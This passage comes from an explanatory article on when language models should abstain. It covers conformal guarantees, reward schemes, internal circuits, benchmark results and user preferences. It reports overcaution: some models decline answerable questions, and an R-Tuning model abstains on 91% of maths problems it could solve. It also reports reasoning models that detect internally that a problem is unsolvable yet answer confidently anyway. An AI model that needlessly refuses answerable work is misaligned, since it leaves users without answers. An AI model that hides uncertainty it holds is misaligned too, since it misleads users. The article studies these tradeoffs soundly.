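| 9 | 60 | 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 45 | 2 | 3% |

Here the method picks a cutoff of nine matches, the lowest for which the last column is no higher than the target. In general, with *n* calibration questions, it requires (wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) to be at most the target rate α.

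The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the model gets the new question wrong. If we also knew the answer to the new question, we could choose the lowest cutoff that left at most five wrong answers among all 100. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, there is at most a 5% chance that it is one of the wrong answers. The cutoff we actually use is at least as strict, because it counts the new question as a wrong answer, and a stricter cutoff never adds wrong answers.

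With fewer than 19 calibration questions, even a perfect record would not meet a 5% target, so the model would always have to abstain. In practice, small calibration sets also made the model abstain more often. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used puzzles that ask when someone could have visited a place, with a target of 10%. With 15 calibration questions, the model abstained on an average of 58% of test questions. With 3,200, it abstained on 11% and gave wrong answers to 6.5%.

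Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a language model to judge whether these answers were right. Based on a manual check of 100 answers, they estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so the error rate among the questions it answers can be higher. In the example with 99 questions, the chosen cutoff leaves four wrong answers among the 60 the model gives, which is nearly 7%. A model that answered one question in ten and got half of those wrong would also meet the 5% target.

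Like the guarantee for Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, this one is an average over questions, so it does not apply to any particular answer. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky choice of calibration questions could produce a cutoff that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that meet the target for, say, 95% of calibration sets.

The proof also requires the new question to be interchangeable with the calibration questions. If a developer calibrates a chatbot on trivia and people then ask it about medicine, the guarantee no longer applies.

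Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that consistency scores also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the model gave the same wrong answer in all 11 samples for eight of the 99 calibration questions, the only cutoff that met the 5% target would make it abstain on every question, so the guarantee would still hold but the model would be useless.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gives a small example with older models. In ten of the test questions, two sources contradicted each other and the model should have abstained. A filter based partly on consistency let GPT-4o answer seven of them, because it picked one source and stuck to it. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient fixed all ten, but it then also declined one of ten questions that it could have answered. (Hintsanen's filter used a fixed cutoff,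 with no conformal guarantee.)

### Guarantees about the answers people see

Readers usually want to know how likely an answer is to be right, given that the model chose to answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee on this probability in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. The user chooses what share of questions the model should answer, and the calibration data give a lower bound on how many of those answers will be right.

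Suppose a model would be right on 50 of every 100 questions, and we let it answer only the 40 it is most confident about. If those include 30 of the 50 it would get right, 30/40, or 75%, of its answers are right. The bound uses the same calculation, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. But the bound uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, so it could be too optimistic if the model happens to do unusually well on that set.

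A better confidence score puts more of the right answers among the 40. Xu, Chen and colleagues base theirs on the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each word separately and are thought to store much of what the model has memorised. The score depends on how strongly and in what direction these blocks change the model's internal state, and on whether the result looks like the states that usually lead to right answers. On six sets of questions, 75% of the answers given were right on average, a higher share than with any of the eight other scores they tested. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

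*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops the assumption that future questions resemble past ones. Its system has no calibration set and adjusts its cutoff during use, based on whether users approve of each answer. It starts with 1,000 possible cutoffs and picks one at random for each question, favouring those that have done well so far. If the model answers and the user objects, every cutoff low enough to allow that answer would have led to the same mistake, so the system can update all of those cutoffs at once.

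They prove that, however the questions change, the error rate among answered questions approaches the target or falls below it, as long as the system doesn't end up abstaining on nearly every question. This can take many questions. With 1,000 cutoffs and 60,000 questions, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the number of wrong answers won't exceed the number the target allows by more than about 3,000, or 5% of the questions.

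The tests show why this margin matters. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a mixture of questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a target error rate of 10%. The model got 7% of its answers wrong when 20% of the questions came from the harder set, and 13.8% wrong when 80% did. In every mixture, its error rate was roughly 5–7% on TriviaQA and 16–21% on Natural Questions. The guarantee covers the whole stream of questions, so someone who mostly asks hard ones can get a much higher error rate than the target.

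A language model also provided the feedback in these tests, and it had access to the correct answers. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may approve a plausible falsehood. The system would then limit how often users object, which could be much less often than it is wrong.

### Training a model to abstain

Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. R-Tuning finds questions the model can't answer correctly, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this for comparison, counting a question as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts.

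Their own method uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of responses to each question, and training makes responses like those that scored above the group's average more likely. Many developers reward correct answers and give all other responses the same lower score. If a group contains only false answers and abstentions, they all score the same, so training doesn't favor abstaining over answering falsely.

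Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. An abstention scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more false answers than right ones. This is the threshold rule with *L* = 1, where the model's repeated attempts are used to estimate its chance of being right.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help it answer. These are the results on test questions from the same set.

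| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored separately | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Scoring abstention as an error produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. Scoring it separately lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and halved the number of false answers. It also worked better on a different subject. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of questions, although the original model could solve 83%. The model trained with separate rewards solved 85% and abstained on fewer than 3%.

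Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a* points, a model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they judge the models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the score when *L* is 1. If each false answer lost 3 points, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining would come first, and if false answers had no penalty, the model that lost 0.5 for abstaining would come first. No single reward for abstaining suits every use, which is also the argument for stating the penalty in the prompt.

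Rewards can affect behaviour well beyond the training questions. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, even though the training involved no tools. Ravikumar thinks the models learned to always produce something because the training never rewarded declining.

Training gives no guarantee about the error rate, but a developer can calibrate a conformal cutoff on the trained model afterwards.

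### What happens inside a model that should abstain

A model may answer a question even though its internal state contains signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions the models could answer, questions with no definite answer, and questions that lacked the information needed to answer them.

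Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an abstention. The sign of this margin, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models partly distinguished them from answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

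Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable dial to each attention head and MLP block. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once with added pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. Most dials moved with the pressure in both runs. Those that did not were attached to parts that mattered to the decision, typically about 5% of the total.

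The parts that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers. Even when a model correctly abstained, its internal state increasingly favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then shifted back towards abstaining. For many unanswerable questions, this late shift is too weak to stop the model from answering.

Amplifying the parts of a model that favour abstention isn't a good way to stop it from answering unanswerable questions. At moderate strengths, this cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable ones they declined from 32% to 42%. Even with these parts at 1,000 times their normal strength, models still answered some unanswerable questions. By contrast, a tenfold amplification of the parts that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

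Reading the signals separately worked better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain, using the contribution of each part of the circuit. It made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. A similar network that read the same number of parts from outside the circuit did no better than the margins. The models therefore had useful information about when to abstain, which they lost when they added the contributions together.

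The gain was smaller, about 7 percentage points, on two sets of questions that the network had not been trained on. The study explains why models answer questions they should decline, but does not address wrong answers to questions that can be answered.

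## How many useful answers do current models give up by abstaining?

In an experiment that Kalai and colleagues ran for the *Nature* version of their paper, four leading models of early 2026 followed a simple rule for abstaining. They gave 3 to 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and 10 to 32 fewer false ones. Later tests show that the loss of right answers varies a great deal with the model and the questions.

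### Abstaining when two responses disagree

The experiment used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, one of which asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two responses were consistent. The final answer was the first response if they were consistent and "I don't know" if they weren't. This method is a cruder version of the consistency score in conformal abstention, with only two samples and no guarantee.

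Kalai and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its score when a wrong answer loses 1 point. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score. For Gemini 3 Pro without the rule, this is 71 − 43 = 28%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with rule | Wrong with rule | Abstained with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
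| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave up one right answer for every two false ones it avoided, and GPT-5 gave up one for every four. The rule therefore improves Gemini 3 Pro's score if the penalty for a false answer is more than about half a point, and GPT-5's if it is more than about a quarter. On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, the rule lowers all four models' scores.

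The models still gave many false answers under the rule, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Of the answers they gave, 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9 points and stated them in the question. Without the rule, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. The rule would not fix this at a penalty of 9. From the figures in the table, Gemini 3 Pro with the rule would score 61 − 3 × 9 = 34 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 3, but 61 − 9 × 9 = −20 at a penalty of 9.

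### What the models would have said if they had guessed

Claude Opus 4.5 already declined a third of the questions without the rule. When the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, it guessed right on about 9 of every 33 questions it had previously declined. Most of those abstentions were therefore sensible, unless false answers do very little harm.

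OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini suggests an even better trade-off. The newer model gave 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer false ones. But these are different models, so some of the gap could come from differences in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and also told both models to guess, which separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of abstaining.

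| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

By abstaining, GPT-5-mini gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so o4-mini led in the ordinary test because it guessed more often.

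### Three ways to calculate a hallucination rate

OpenAI divides the number of false answers by the total number of questions. Others use a different denominator, which can change the result a lot. These are the rates for OpenAI's two models, calculated from the figures on its page.

| False answers as a share of... | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 75% | 26% |
| questions the model answered | 76% | 54% |
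| questions the model did not get right | 99% | 33% |

The last definition comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It divides incorrect answers by the total of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The result is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

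This rate can be high even for a knowledgeable model that gives few wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. Another model gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45. Its rate is only 50%, although it gives more than five times as many wrong answers.

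In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together, these figures imply that it got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong.

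| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 abstained or gave a partial answer on about 10% of questions, and Carbon did so on about 37%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 9 more right answers than Carbon, but also 17 more false ones. Carbon is the better choice if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a similar profile. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy but 15th for how rarely it hallucinated.

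The model with the lowest hallucination rate is not necessarily the most useful either. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. OpenAI's page suggests one reason small models can do well by this measure. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate which of its answers are likely to be correct.

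### What the companies report

Newer models don't always abstain more. According to its system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to outside sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, so the extra wrong answers must have slightly outnumbered the extra right ones. The change is a small loss if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, and a gain if the penalty is much smaller.

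Claude Mythos Preview was more cautious on a test of facts in several languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of its system card, reports that it answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest error rate of the models compared. It therefore answered at most 32.7% of the questions correctly.

A company's headline rate can also change with the details of the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. Users cannot tell from either Astra figure how many questions the model declined.

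### Questions that have no answer

So far, every question has had a right answer. People also ask questions that nobody can answer, or that leave out something essential, and a good model has to decline these while still answering the rest. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions to test this. Some of the unanswerable ones are mathematics problems cut down to their final question, without the information needed to answer it. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by pointing out what is missing.

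Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall but poor precision. The 2024 and early 2025 models tested generally had high precision, so few of their abstentions were needless, but their recall was often poor. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

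Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. Letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it.

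A prompt describing when to abstain helped, with no significant loss of precision. This suggests the older models could have abstained more without giving up many useful answers.

### Questions that a model declines needlessly

Some newer models abstain far more. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question had one right option, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". A second version of each question replaced the right option with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered both versions three times.

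The last column is for the version without a correct option, and the other columns are for the version with one. The shares of correct and wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores and abstention rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained with no right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
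| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |

When a correct option was available, Astra answered little more than a third of the questions, and about nine in ten of those answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, even when every option was wrong.

An ideal model would abstain much more often after the right option disappeared, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. It rose by about 11 points for Astra and Fable 5.1, and the changes for the other six were small enough to be due to chance. The models therefore differ mostly in how willing they are to answer in general, and little in whether they can tell that a right answer is available.

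Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when a right option is present. I think that is too harsh on a model that doesn't know the answer. A random guess among the four options has a 25% chance of being right, so with a 1-point penalty for false answers, the model should abstain. But Astra probably gave up some right answers by abstaining. If it could have matched Sol's results by guessing, it gave up 24 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 39 false ones, a much worse rate than GPT-5-mini's on SimpleQA. The questions may also contain mistakes, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

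Models can also abstain when the text they are given is sufficient to answer the question. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which small models abstained or made mistakes despite having sufficient text, while large models tended to answer incorrectly when the text was insufficient.

### Can training lower the price?

Earlier studies cited in *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that teaching models to abstain made the answers they gave more accurate but reduced the share of all questions they got right. That loss can be small. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics and tested them on AIME, a difficult American school competition. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the error rate was 79.1%. Their most cautious setting cut it to 8.9%, while the share of problems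 solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model gave up about one right answer for every 23 false ones it avoided. The loss was small partly because the model could solve at most 21% of the problems with ordinary training.

The obvious way to train such a model is to give it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a false one and a score in between for abstaining. Arora and colleagues found that this could produce a model that always abstains. Once a model abstains nearly every time, it rarely tries answering, so further training has little effect on it.

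They instead train the model to maximise

(1 − *c*) ln *S* + *c* ln(1 − *E*),

where *S* is its chance of solving the problem, *E* is its chance of giving a false answer, and *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious it should be. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and a model solves a problem 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. If it learned to solve the problem 2% of the time, its average reward under the obvious method would rise by only 0.005 points, from 0.505 to 0.51. The expression above would rise by about 0.35, so the model has a much stronger incentive to keep trying.

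Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution and stated the level in the prompt, much as an open rubric states the penalty. They told the model to attempt every problem at one extreme, and to be careful and avoid guessing at the other.

### What users choose

Companies may worry that people will stop using a chatbot that often says "I don't know". With the consistency rule, Grok 4 would decline almost half the questions in SimpleQA. Everyday questions may be easier, but even a chatbot that declined far fewer of them could annoy users.

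Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, found some support for this worry. They showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events that the model knew nothing about. One response said that the model might not know the answer, and the other gave false information. Participants knew from the instructions that the confident response was false, but they still preferred it in 247 of 355 choices, or about 70%.

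Another 80 people made the same kind of choice and then judged whether a sentence in the response they had picked was true. Anyone who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before correcting their answer. The group preferred the falsehood almost as often, in 68% of choices.

The participants' opinions didn't match their choices. They rated accurate responses as more important than confident but inaccurate ones, and some commented that "I don't know" answers made them trust ChatGPT more.

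I would not conclude from this that most people want false answers. The participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, they hadn't asked the questions themselves, and nothing they cared about depended on the answers. They may have just picked the response that looked more complete. The statistical test also treated each person's five choices as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The study didn't follow people over time to see whether they kept using a chatbot that had misled them.

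In another part of the study, participants chose between an ordinary response and a version that underlined true statements and crossed out false ones. They chose the ordinary version about 60% of the time, and some found it neater. That fell to 51% when people had to check a sentence afterwards, which suggests that responsibility can affect which version people prefer.

These preferences could affect how models behave even if no user leaves, because developers often train chatbots on people's choices between responses. A preference for confident falsehoods could teach a model to guess. Imamura cites similar evidence that people's ratings sometimes favour agreeable or convincing answers over truthful ones.

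### A trivia question and a drug dose

How often a model should abstain depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a false answer to a trivia question among friends loses a quarter of a point. Gemini 3 Pro's results on SimpleQA would then score 71 − 28/4 = 64 points per 100 questions without the consistency rule and about 59 with it. The rule gives up too many right answers here, so users have good reason to find it annoying.

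For a drug dose, the penalty for a false answer might be 99 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. If Gemini 3 Pro made errors about doses as often as it does on SimpleQA, it would score about −2,700 without the rule and −830 with it. Declining every question would score 0. A company that set the same level of caution for quiz and dose questions would either frustrate quiz players by declining too often or endanger patients by answering too often.

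A model can sometimes abstain without giving up anything useful. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. If the model assumed 30 kg, it would answer 150 mg, which is three times the prescribed dose for a 10 kg dog. It could instead ask for the dog's weight, or tell the owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by 5. AbstentionBench counts both replies as abstentions, and both are much more helpful than "I don't know", which might leave the owner to guess.
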